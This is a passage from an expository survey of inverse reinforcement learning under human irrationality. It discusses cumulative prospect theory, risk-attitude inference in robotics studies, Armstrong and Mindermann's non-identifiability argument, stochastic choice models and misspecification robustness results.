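The weighting function w gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Applying it separately to every outcome would lead to absurd choices. In a lottery with equal chances of $91, $92 and so on up to $100, each of the ten prizes would get a weight of 0.186, for a total of 1.86. A person would then prefer the lottery to a certain $100, even though no prize is larger.

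CPT avoids this with *rank-dependent* weights. The weight of a gain is w(chance of doing at least this well) − w(chance of doing better). For losses, the ranking starts from the worst outcome. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the rule with a die roll that pays the number shown in dollars if it is even and loses that amount if it is odd.

| Roll | Outcome | Probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
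| 6 | +$6 | 0.167 | 0.239 |
| 4 | +$4 | 0.167 | 0.097 |
| 2 | +$2 | 0.167 | 0.085 |
| 1 | −$1 | 0.167 | 0.105 |
| 3 | −$3 | 0.167 | 0.119 |
| 5 | −$5 | 0.167 | 0.231 |

The extreme outcomes get the most weight. The game pays 50 cents on average, but its CPT score (the sum of each outcome's value times its weight) is −1.4, so a person with these parameters refuses to play.

Weighting also allows Allais's pattern. A 1 per cent chance of nothing reduces the total weight of B's prizes from 1 to 0.912, while raising the chance of a prize from 10 to 11 per cent adds only 0.009 to its weight. A person with these weights chooses both A and D if they value the larger prize between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as the smaller one. Without distortion, no ratio would produce both choices, because A requires a ratio below 1.1 and D requires one above it. However, the 1992 value function values $5 million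 4.1 times as much as $1 million, so the estimates do not predict the choice of A in Allais's own example. They would predict both choices if the larger prize were $1.4 million. The estimates may fail for millions because they come from prizes of no more than $400.

### Where the 1992 estimates come from

Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and certain amounts. The researchers used these choices to work out which certain amount each student found as good as each gamble. The table shows the median amounts for gambles with a single prize or loss of $100.

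| Chance | Winning $100 is as good as a certain gain of | Losing $100 is as bad as a certain loss of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 | $8 |
| 50% | $36 | $42 |
| 95% | $78 | $84 |

A 5 per cent chance of $100 is worth only $5 on average, so the typical student was risk seeking about unlikely gains. The same student was cautious about likely gains and unlikely losses, and took risks to avoid likely losses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed this full *fourfold pattern*. In separate questions about gambles that could win or lose, the typical student accepted an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible gain was at least $202.

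The researchers fitted the value and weighting functions to each student separately and reported the median parameters. Individual answers were noisy. When students valued the same gamble in different sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55.

### The courier's reference point

A courier who normally takes the motorway might treat its 30 minutes as the reference point. The shortcut then offers a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 minutes and a 10 per cent chance of losing 60. Its score is

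0.712 × 10^0.88 − 0.170 × 2.25 × 60^0.88 = 5.4 − 14.1 = −8.7.

The motorway scores 0, so the courier prefers it. The jam has a weight of 0.17 instead of 0.10, whether the courier overestimates its risk or knows the risk and still gives it extra weight. If the courier chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.16 per unit of score, they take the motorway on 80 per cent of trips, as before.

Now suppose the courier has come to expect a trip of 20 minutes, the shortcut's usual time. Taking the motorway then means a certain loss of 10 minutes, while the shortcut gives a 90 per cent chance of losing nothing.

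| Reference point | Shortcut | Motorway | Preferred road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | −16.1 | −17.1 | shortcut |
| 30 minutes | −8.7 | 0 | motorway |
| 40 minutes | −2.0 | 7.6 | motorway |

With the same β, the share of trips by the shortcut rises from 20 to 54 per cent, although the roads, the traffic and the courier's dislike of delay have not changed. An observer who assumes the wrong reference point would have to explain the difference by changing the reward or another parameter. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that there is no formal theory of how people frame a choice, including how they settle on a reference point.

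### How well the theory holds up

*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020) repeated Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries. Kahneman and Tversky had based their theory on 20 choices, which they organised into 13 contrasts. The new study replicated 12 of the 13 contrasts and 94 per cent of the individual results, although some effects were weaker than in the original. This is strong evidence for patterns such as the extra weight on small probabilities, but the study did not test the four numbers from 1992.

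A published response, *Replications will not help*, objects that prospect theory does not account for differences between individuals. Researchers can fit separate parameters for each person, as the 1992 study did, but if the answers are as noisy as those students' were, the estimates are unreliable unless each person gives many answers.

Loss aversion is the most disputed part of the theory. In Chapman and colleagues' surveys of the US population, about half of people would accept gambles that lose money on average. If the other 1992 estimates are right, someone accepts an even chance of winning one amount or losing a larger one only if λ is below 0.93, meaning losses count for less than gains. An observer who assumes λ = 2.25 for everyone would therefore misread many people.

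CPT with a power value function also cannot explain why Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious as the cash prizes grew. Under this model, as under a coherent risk measure, multiplying every prize by the same factor leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman paid their students a flat fee and argued that tying payment to choices makes little difference, but in Holt and Laury's experiment doing so mattered a great deal when the prizes were large.

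### A value function inside the learning rule

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, add a prospect-style value function to *Q-learning*, an algorithm that estimates Q-values by trial and error. After each step, an ordinary Q-learning agent calculates the surprise

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward it has just received. This is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the agent expected. The agent then adjusts Q(s, a) by a small fraction of y. In Ratliff and Mazumdar's version, it adjusts by a fraction of v(y), where v treats good surprises as gains and bad ones as losses. The agent's current expectation therefore serves as the reference point.

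Suppose the courier learns this way, with bad surprises counting 2.25 times as much as good ones and no other distortion. The estimate for the shortcut settles at 34 minutes. At that point, a good trip is 14 minutes better than expected and a jam is 56 minutes worse, and the two effects cancel:

0.9 × 14 = 0.1 × 2.25 × 56 = 12.6.

The courier therefore prefers the motorway. Without loss aversion, the estimate would settle at the true average of 27 minutes.

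For the inverse problem, Ratliff and Mazumdar take the rewards as known and infer the parameters of v. They assume the demonstrator chooses by the Boltzmann formula and derive an equation for how the Q-values change with each parameter. Their algorithm uses this equation to adjust the parameters step by step until the observed actions are as probable as possible. The usual power function causes numerical problems because its slope becomes infinite at the reference point, so they also use a slightly smoothed version.

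In one test, simulated agents moved around a grid with a goal, a trap and some squares that carried small penalties. Each move went in the intended direction 93 per cent of the time. After 1,000 runs by each agent, the learned policies differed from the true ones by less than 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

The researchers also fitted an exponential curve to 10,000 runs by an agent with a prospect-style value function. This was the wrong type of curve, because an exponential cannot represent both caution about gains and risk seeking about losses. Its average error was 0.054, compared with 0.015 for the correct type. The wrong model still predicted the agent's most likely path correctly, so that path alone would not have revealed the mistake.

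The other test used real prices and travel times from Uber data for Washington, D.C. Simulated passengers with known value functions decided whether to take a ride at the current price or wait for the price to change. The average error was at most 0.013. Because the passengers were simulated, neither test shows that people learn or choose this way.

### Drivers, cup towers and mazes

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) tested CPT on people. They replaced each action's expected reward in the Boltzmann formula with its CPT score and compared this model with the ordinary risk-neutral one.

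In the first study, 30 people online imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Stopping meant paying a late fee, and accelerating meant paying a $500 fine if the light turned red. Most people stopped, even when there was only a 5 per cent chance of a red light and accelerating was better on average. When one option was much better than the other, people chose it 93 per cent of the time.

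The CPT model reproduced people's answers better overall, and all of its advantage came from the cases with a 5 per cent chance of a red light. However, Kwon and colleagues tested each model on the same answers they had fitted it to. With only two options, CPT has enough parameters to match almost any split, while the risk-neutral model can never give the option with the lower expected reward a probability above 50 per cent. The results therefore count against risk neutrality but are weak evidence for CPT in particular.

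In the next task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people in an online study chose the stable tower, and the ten people in a laboratory study chose it in 75 per cent of trials.

The 1992 estimates do not predict this choice if the reference point is zero. They give the 20 per cent chance of 105 points a weight of 0.26, so the unstable tower scores 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. If people instead see the guaranteed 20 points as already theirs, the unstable tower scores −8.0 and the stable one 0. Kwon and colleagues fitted the parameters to people's choices, so their model did not depend on the 1992 values.

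In the laboratory, a robot that used the risk-neutral model predicted that people would build the unstable tower, and it often reached for the same cup as the person. When the robot used CPT, people finished sooner and its arm moved a shorter distance. Both differences were statistically significant, although each person completed only one final trial with each robot.

In the most demanding test of CPT, seventeen people played two maze games. Each game had a 95 per cent chance of using one set of rewards and a 5 per cent chance of using another. The researchers fitted the models to each person's moves in one game and tested them on the other. The CPT model predicted the new moves significantly better.

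In the test maze, 12 of the 17 people gave up a guaranteed reward of 2 for a 5 per cent chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Fifteen of the 17 accepted a lower average reward to avoid a 5 per cent chance of losing 10. The 1992 estimates predict both majority choices. CVaR cannot explain the first choice, because a demonstrator who maximises CVaR never prefers a gamble to a guaranteed reward larger than the gamble's average.

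### Learning a reward and a risk attitude together

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) jointly infer the reward and the parameters of cumulative prospect theory (CPT). In their simulation, a robot moves among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces. It can take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and the researchers simulate each action 50 times. They describe each result by five features, including the robot's progress, its distance from pedestrians and the number of collisions.

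A simulated user compares pairs of actions and usually prefers the one with the higher score, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Some users score actions by expected utility, some by CPT with the 1992 parameters, and some by CPT with stronger distortions. Both kinds of CPT user have the same weighting formula, which differs from the 1992 formula. If a collision is the worst outcome and happens in one of the 50 simulations, the users with stronger distortions give it a weight of 0.14 instead of its frequency, 0.02.

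Tung and colleagues measured *regret*, the loss in value to the user when the learned model picks an action in a new scene. The CPT learner had less regret than the simpler learner when users followed CPT, and the difference remained even with more data. When users followed expected utility, the simpler learner did better because the extra CPT parameters made learning less efficient.

The paper treats lower regret as a sign of better reward recovery, but regret can come from either a wrong reward or a wrong way of handling risk. Even with the correct reward, a learner that chooses by expected utility would sometimes choose differently from a CPT user. Comparing the learned feature weights with the true ones would separate the two errors.

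Tung and colleagues leave tests on people to future work. Such tests could show whether people who watch a robot overweight rare collisions at all. Someone who sees a few video clips may never see a collision, and Tversky and Kahneman note that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. A real user's true reward is unknown, so a good test would also include choices between certain outcomes. If the model has separated the reward from the attitude to risk, the reward it learned from risky choices should also predict these riskless ones.

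### Plans that change on the way

The 1992 experiment used single choices, but most IRL concerns sequences of choices. The reference point could stay fixed from the start, change after every step or apply only to the final total. If the courier judges each trip against 30 minutes, they prefer the motorway every time. If they judge a hundred trips together against 3,000 minutes, they prefer a hundred shortcuts, because a net loss is unlikely over so many trips.

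Distorted probabilities can also make people change their plans. Suppose a ticket gives a 10 per cent chance of reaching a second stage, where its holder can take a certain $100 or an even chance of $200. At the start, the choice is between a 10 per cent chance of $100, which scores 10.7, and a 5 per cent chance of $200, which scores 13.9, so the holder plans to gamble. But if they reach the second stage, the certain $100 scores 57.5 and the gamble 44.5, so they take the $100. Someone who follows expected utility would never change their mind in this way, because the 10 per cent chance reduces the value of both options in the same proportion.

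An observer must therefore also assume something about how the demonstrator handles such conflicts. Some people stick to their original plan, some make a new choice at each stage, and others foresee the change and plan around it.

Ratliff and Mazumdar avoid the conflict by valuing one step at a time, working backwards. But if CPT's probability weights apply at each step, the result depends on how the demonstrator divides events into steps. A single 5 per cent chance of a gain has a weight of 0.132. A 10 per cent chance followed by a 50 per cent chance has the same overall probability but a weight of 0.186 × 0.421 = 0.078.

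### The cost of planning

*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) instead applies CPT once, to the final outcomes of a complete plan. In its example, someone with a betting coupon chooses between two bets. The safe bet has a 95 per cent chance of paying €20. The risky bet costs €5 and has a 51 per cent chance of a net gain of €50, a 5 per cent chance of breaking even and a 44 per cent chance of losing the €5. The risky bet is worth more on average, €23.30 against €19, but the safe one has the higher CPT score, 11.1 against 10.2. With two coupons, the best plan under CPT is to make one bet of each kind, while a risk-neutral person would make the risky bet twice.

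This makes planning harder. The planner can no longer find the best action in each state separately, because a decision weight depends on how an outcome ranks among all the others that the plan could produce. Brihaye and colleagues propose an algorithm that approximates the set of probability distributions over final outcomes that plans could achieve, then searches this set for the distribution with the highest CPT score. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with the number of different final outcomes. They argue that there are usually few such outcomes, which is true of the coupons but less so of a long task in which every step adds to the total.

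Brihaye and colleagues also prove that the best plan under CPT may require random choices. For example, a 50 per cent chance of $20 has a CPT value of 5.9, and a 5 per cent chance of $100 has a value of 7.6. Tossing a coin to decide between them has a value of 8.2, more than either gamble alone. The coin toss halves the chance of winning $100 but reduces its decision weight by less than a third, from 0.132 to 0.091. An observer who sees a person switch between the two gambles might mistake the best plan under CPT for noise.

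### More parameters, more data

CPT adds two exponents, λ, two weighting parameters and a reference point to the unknowns. The courier's record of taking the motorway on 80 per cent of trips cannot determine all of these, let alone the reward. Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot with too little data could overfit, though they gave both models the same amount of data in their studies.

One remedy is to fix some of the parameters at published values, but people differ widely, especially in loss aversion. Another is to estimate them from separate questions about gambles with known prizes, and then use them to interpret the person's behaviour. Liu and colleagues use such questions to identify how a person distorts probabilities. They warn that the algorithm can become overconfident if it updates too strongly after each answer, and learns slowly if it updates too weakly. Their method does not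 treat gains and losses differently, so using it for CPT would require adding questions about both. The answers would help only if the person used the same reference point and weights in the questions as in the task. Lazzati and Metelli's study gives reason to doubt this, because a standard curve predicted most participants' play better than their own answers about single gambles did.

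## Separating reward from risk attitude, belief and noise

The courier takes the motorway on 80 per cent of trips. Extra weight on the worst case and a 58-minute penalty for any trip of over an hour can each explain this, and so can a false belief about how often the shortcut jams. A risk-neutral courier with no special dislike of long trips expects the shortcut to take 32.8 minutes if they think it jams 18.3 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

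These three couriers behave identically on the two original roads, but two other choices would tell them apart. One is the earlier choice between the free road, which always takes 65 minutes, and the slightly faster toll road. The other is a bet in which the depot offers a courier who is working elsewhere either 15 minutes off for certain or 100 minutes off if the shortcut jams that day.

| Explanation | Takes the free road | Takes the bet |
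|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on the worst case | 88% | 5% |
| Penalty for trips over an hour | almost never | 8% |
| Belief that jams are common | 88% | 84% |

The choice between roads without uncertainty distinguishes a hatred of lateness from an aversion to risk. The bet distinguishes an aversion to risk from a false belief about jams, because the courier now benefits from a jam. A courier who expects many jams values the bet at 18.3 minutes, while one who dislikes risk values it at only 9.1 minutes. Either choice distinguishes a hatred of lateness from a false belief.

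This works only because the observer started with a list of three explanations. A courier who knows the true rate but gives rare events too much weight, as in prospect theory, may also take the bet. Showing the courier the traffic records would distinguish this case from a false belief, but the observer has to think of the possibility first. Ideally, the observer would learn both the reward and the behavioural model from the same behaviour, without any list.

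### Any reward fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's reward function and their *planner*, the model of how they turn reward into behaviour. They make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

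The argument begins with a short proof that any reward fits any policy, because any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy. For the commuter who rides a bicycle in good condition and has a worn one serviced, at least four strange explanations fit the behavior as well as the true one.

| What the commuter wants | How the commuter acts |
|---|---|
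| Nothing, since every reward is 0 | Follows a fixed rule that has nothing to do with rewards |
| To ride when the bicycle is sound and service it when it is worn, for their own sake | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing exactly those things | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The opposite of the true rewards | Plans ahead perfectly to get the lowest return |

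An assistant that adopted the explanation in the last row would work against the commuter. Armstrong and Mindermann also give a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an assistant does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

New environments can reduce the partial identifiability of a reward under a fixed behavioural model, but they cannot help here, because the observer's knowledge already covers every environment. One can object that the proof is trivial and that nobody would take seriously a planner that ignores rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that the result is unsurprising. Similar results exist for all machine learning, and a preference for simple hypotheses usually overcomes them. The rest of the argument is about whether that works here.

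### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running an explanation's planner on its reward produces the policy and takes only one more instruction, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The strange explanations come close to this minimum. A planner that follows the policy whatever the reward adds almost nothing to that description, and neither does a reward of 1 for following the policy. Reversing the true explanation takes only two changes of sign, one in the planner and one in the reward.

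Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. To address this, Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as finding the best action, have short programs. They don't specify how short these programs must be. The restriction seems fair, because nobody could design a language around the true explanation without already knowing it.

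They also consider other measures of simplicity:

- Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the person who wants nothing, because that planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself.
- Limiting only the complexity of the reward leaves the same person, whose reward could not be simpler. Limiting only the complexity of the planner leaves the person who does everything for its own sake.
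- Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes both people, but one could combine them by using one explanation in half of all situations and the other in the rest.

The proof bounds the difference in complexity between the true explanation and its reverse, but does not show that it is zero, and even a small difference could matter. In the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But there is little reason to expect the true explanation to be the simpler one, since "maximise" is no longer than "minimise", and a reward of +1 is no longer than one of −1.

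In the last part of the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the strange ones. They support this with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation would have to give the size of this effect for each person and product, and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to identify which choices are mistakes, and people disagree about this. Some people change their minds about which answer to Allais's problem is rational after hearing an argument for the other answer.

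The weakest part of the argument is the conjecture that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is a wrong one. A person's wants and habits of thought produce their behaviour, so the shortest description of the behaviour might well contain them, and the true explanation would then be nearly as short as any other. But a strange explanation built from the same description would be only slightly longer, so even if the conjecture is false, simplicity is not enough to clearly identify the true explanation.

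### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

In one example, a poker player, Alice, has a strong hand against Bob and must call or fold. She calls. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think from his confident play that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites. The details of her reasoning could show which one she has, but only to an observer who knows what each part of that reasoning means.

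The courier example already relies on such an assumption. The risk-neutral observer assumed that the courier does not enjoy delay, although a taste for delay would have fitted the record perfectly. An observer might also assume that a courier who changes roads after reading the traffic records has corrected a mistake rather than acquired a new taste. Both assumptions are sensible, but neither follows from the record of trips.

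### When caution looks like noise

Even if the observer knows the form of the behavioural model, changing one of its parameters can have much the same effect on choices as changing another. Suppose a person chooses between a certain payoff of 3 and a gamble that pays 8 or 1 with equal probability. Their utility for a payoff x is (1 − exp(−rx))/r, so a larger r means more caution, and they choose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The second column of the table shows how often they take the certain 3. The other two columns use different kinds of noise.

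| r | Noise in utilities | Noise in certainty equivalents | Noise in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 53% | 60% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 70% | 83% |
| 1 | 53% | 79% | 97% |
| 2 | 51% | 84% | over 99% |
| 5 | 50% | 87% | over 99% |

In the Boltzmann model, a moderately cautious person with r = 0.4 and a very cautious one with r = 1 both choose the certain option 53 per cent of the time. Raising r makes the gamble less attractive, but it also shrinks every utility. The certain option has a utility of 1.75 and the gamble 1.61 when r is 0.4, compared with 0.95 and 0.82 when r is 1, so the gap is almost the same. When r is 5, both utilities are close to 0.2 and the person chooses each option about half the time.

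*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) proves that beyond some level of caution, the predicted chance of taking the riskier gamble starts to rise as caution increases. This problem arises with exponential and power utilities, for every pair of gambles in which bolder people prefer one and more cautious people the other. It occurs with any noise that affects the options independently and in the same way, not just with the Boltzmann formula.

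This also limits how much caution an observer can detect. With β = 1, the model predicts that someone takes the certain 3 at most 55 per cent of the time, whatever the value of r, so it cannot explain someone who takes it 80 per cent of the time. If β is also unknown, many pairs of values fit, such as r = 0.4 with β = 10 and r = 2 with β = 43.

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend putting the randomness in r itself. The person draws a slightly different r each time and then chooses the best option without error. Whenever the drawn r is above 0.28, the person prefers the certain 3, so the chance of this choice always rises with their typical r. In the last column, the chance is 1/(1 + exp(−5(r − 0.28))), where r is the typical value and the 5 sets how much the draws vary. An observer who does not know this spread still cannot recover r from a single choice rate. Real people also occasionally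 take an option that is worse at every r, which would never happen under this model, so Apesteguia and Ballester add a small chance of a slip.

Researchers fitted the standard model and the random-parameter model to 7,928 choices by 253 Danish adults, using a power utility whose risk-aversion parameter is 0 for risk neutrality and 1 for logarithmic utility. Average risk aversion was 0.66 under the standard model and 0.75 under the random-parameter model. For the most cautious fifth of participants, the standard model gave 1.46 and the random-parameter model gave 1.87. When the researchers fixed the noise parameters at their values for the whole sample, the standard model's estimate for this group fell to 0.71, while the random-parameter model's was 1.92. The gap between the models is wider for more cautious participants, as the theory predicts, though the participants' true risk attitudes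 are unknown.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept much of this criticism but think it goes too far. If two gambles have the same worst outcome but one has slightly more variable good outcomes, an extremely cautious person, who cares almost only about the worst outcome, is nearly indifferent between them. A moderately cautious person clearly prefers the less variable gamble, and so should choose it more reliably than the extremely cautious person does. In a model where the strength of a preference affects how reliably people act on it, more caution should therefore not always lead to safer choices.

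For exponential utilities, Keffert and Schweizer defend a model that first converts each gamble into its *certainty equivalent*, the certain amount a person values equally, and then adds noise. In the example, the gamble's certainty equivalent falls from 4.5 at r = 0 to 1.7 at r = 1, and the table's third column rises steadily. With power utilities, this model is safe only if one option is certain. Keffert and Schweizer also find that estimating a separate noise level for each person removes most of the distortion in the standard model. The courier's rule avoids the problem because it converts risk into minutes before noise is added, so more weight on the worst case always means more trips by motorway.

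### Beliefs and wants

A false belief can look like an unusual preference, as with the commuter who thought a service did nothing. This happens because, as Rawat and Rust explain, choices reveal the difference between the soft Q-values of two actions, but not how much of that difference comes from rewards and how much from expectations.

In an extreme example, the reward for each action equals the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Every state then has a soft value of exactly 0, so the future never affects the choice, and the reward reproduces the behaviour under any beliefs and any discount rate. This models the person as choosing noisily and valuing each action only for its own sake.

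To recover the true rewards, econometricians usually assume that beliefs are correct, that they know the discount rate, and that they know the reward of one action in each state. Suppose a commuter follows the maximum causal entropy model with β = 1. The observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount rate of 0.5 and the reward of 0 for a service. The commuter services a sound bicycle on 3.58 per cent of mornings and a worn one on 60.1 per cent. The observer can then work out the reward for riding a worn bicycle:

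1. In this model, the value of a state equals the soft Q-value of any action minus the logarithm of its probability. Servicing a sound bicycle leaves it sound, so its value V satisfies V = 0.5V − log 0.0358, which gives 6.66.
2. Servicing a worn bicycle also produces a sound one, so it has a soft Q-value of 3.33. A worn bicycle is therefore worth 3.33 − log 0.601 = 3.84.
3. The commuter rides a worn bicycle 39.9 per cent of the time, so riding it has a soft Q-value of 3.84 + log 0.399 = 2.92.
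4. A ridden worn bicycle stays worn, so 1.92 of this comes from the future. The remaining 1.00 is the reward, which is correct.

The calculation would still produce an answer if its assumptions were false. If the courier actually believes the chance of a jam is 18.3 per cent, an observer who assumes correct beliefs will mistake this error for a dislike of long trips. Algorithms that learn directly from recorded events, without modelling beliefs, have the same problem because, as Rawat and Rust point out, they implicitly assume that beliefs are correct.

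Other assumptions can take the place of known rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that observing the same person in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the reward up to a constant, provided the person's beliefs are correct in both. Yao and colleagues showed that observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal both the rewards and the discount rate. The study of tennis players, which attributed their poor choices to distorted beliefs about their serves, had to restrict the form of those beliefs even though it took the rewards as known. Rawat and Rust note that there is little research on how to distinguish distorted beliefs from an inability to find the best action. They are more hopeful about prediction, because some forecasts are the same under every reward that fits the observed behavior.

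### An attempt to learn the biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a demonstrator's planner from data. They looked for mild assumptions that would get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They assumed throughout that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption alone is not enough, because someone who perfectly minimises the reversed reward also plans consistently. They therefore tested two additional assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

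- *Known rewards on some tasks.* A neural network learns how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions on tasks where the rewards are known. The algorithm then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the behaviour on other tasks.
- *A demonstrator who is close to optimal.* The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent. The algorithm then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrator.

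The tasks were mazes on a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards and moves sometimes slipped sideways. The researchers simulated an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones. One was short-sighted, one overestimated the chance that moves would go as planned, and one underestimated it. The other two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, but one walked into temptations while the other planned around them. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The algorithm with known rewards used 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations to learn the planner.

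The researchers scored each inferred reward by finding the optimal plan for it and measuring how much true reward that plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The first four columns of results use the same type of neural network, and the last column uses an exact calculation that assumes near-optimal behaviour.

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn, known rewards | Learn, close to optimal | Exact planner |
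|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Walks into temptation | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Noisy, no bias | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy, walks into temptation | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |

Among the neural networks, those that learned the planner did better on average than those that used either fixed assumption. But with an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, while the two learning algorithms earned 86.9 and 86.2 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from the networks' imprecision outweighs the benefit of learning biases.

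Their detailed results support that conclusion for the six demonstrators without noise. The exact planner did better than both learning algorithms for all six, although it ignored their biases. It did much worse for most of the noisy demonstrators. A fairer comparison would have used an exact planner that assumed the right amount of noise.

The task also kept the gains small. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals its location, however odd the route, and an agent can then go there and stay. Biases would do more harm in a task where the size of every reward mattered.

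When the system was not first trained on an optimal agent, acting on its inferred rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. Yet it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions in mazes with the same rewards and new walls, compared with 64 per cent with the initial training. As Armstrong and Mindermann's argument suggests, a system can predict behaviour well in new situations even when it infers the demonstrator's rewards badly.

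All the demonstrators were simulated, and each kept the same bias in every maze. Real people probably have different habits in different kinds of task, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Skalse and Abate expect that learning from data can make behavioural models more accurate, but they do not expect it ever to remove misspecification completely.

### Evidence that narrows the range

Varied environments help only if the competing explanations predict different choices in them. Suppose an observer watches the courier on many roads like the shortcut, each with a different chance p of a jam. Over the range of realistic jam rates, three different couriers would treat such a road as taking about 20 + 128p minutes: one who minimises CVaR with α = 0.547, one with a 58-minute penalty for trips over an hour, and one who thinks jams are 1.83 times as common as they are. Observing more of these roads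 would not separate the three. Roads where a jammed trip takes only 50 minutes would distinguish the courier with the penalty from the other two, because the penalty would never apply.

Lazzati and Metelli's method of learning utilities also benefits from several environments. They distinguish between learning a person's utility when the reward is known, learning the reward when the utility is known, and learning both. They call the last problem the most interesting and challenging, and leave it for later work.

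Tasks with known rewards help because any odd behaviour on them must come from beliefs, noise or attitude to risk. An employer could pay the courier only for the time saved on a set of test trips, to learn how the courier handles risk before interpreting ordinary trips. The results apply to ordinary trips only if the courier drives the same way when working for the bonus.

Direct questions can be the easiest way to get evidence. Asking the courier how often the shortcut jams tests the false belief, and asking whether a trip of 65 minutes causes any special trouble tests the penalty. People's answers may not match their behaviour, as Lazzati and Metelli found with questions about single gambles. An answer is also an action, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. A planner that always gives false answers can fit the record as well as one that gives true answers. Believing the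 courier is therefore a normative assumption, though most people would be happy to make it.

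## What theory says about the error from a wrong model

Varied tasks and direct questions can rule out some explanations of a person's behaviour, but the remaining model will still be wrong in places. Several theorems describe how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. Some of the results are reassuring and others alarming, mostly because they assume different sets of possible rewards and use different measures of error.

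### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner with unlimited data that assumes the model f, while the demonstrator actually behaves according to g. They call f *robust* to g if every reward that the learner could infer is equivalent to the true one:

if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ is equivalent to R₂.

Three further conditions exclude odd cases. The two models must differ, f must recover an equivalent reward when f is the true model, and f must be able to produce every policy that g produces. Without the last condition, the learner might see behaviour that is impossible under its model.

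Skalse and Abate use two standards for when two rewards are equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to have the same optimal policies in the given environment, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The weaker standard is enough for a machine that can find and follow an optimal policy, but one that may have to follow a suboptimal policy needs the full ranking. The commuter's two possible rewards, (4, 1) and (4, −100), meet only the weaker standard.

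Skalse and Abate also prove that an assumed model f is robust to the true model g exactly when the demonstrator always behaves as f would predict for some reward equivalent to the true one. A wrong β meets this condition, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

### What the standard models tolerate

| Assumed model | Gets the optimal policies right | Gets the full ranking right |
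|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | if the demonstrator's likeliest action is always the optimal one | only if the sole error is in β |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple condition known | only if the sole error is in the weight on randomness |
| Optimality | not if the model is wrong in any way | never |

The exact condition for the Boltzmann model is that in every state s,

argmax_a π(a | s) = argmax_a Q\*(s, a),

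where argmax picks out the action, or tied actions, with the highest value. The demonstrator must also take every action with some positive probability, though Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to cope without this.

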